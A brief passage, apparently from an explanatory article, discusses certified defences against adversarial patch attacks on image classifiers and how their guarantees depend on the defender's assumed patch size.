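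The limits on the attack are the defender's guess about what an attacker will do. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the size or shape of the patch undermines the protection. Overestimating it requires larger masks, which reduces the number of images the defender can certify. Certified accuracy measures how well a defence works against attacks within the chosen limits, but it does not show whether real attackers will stay within them.
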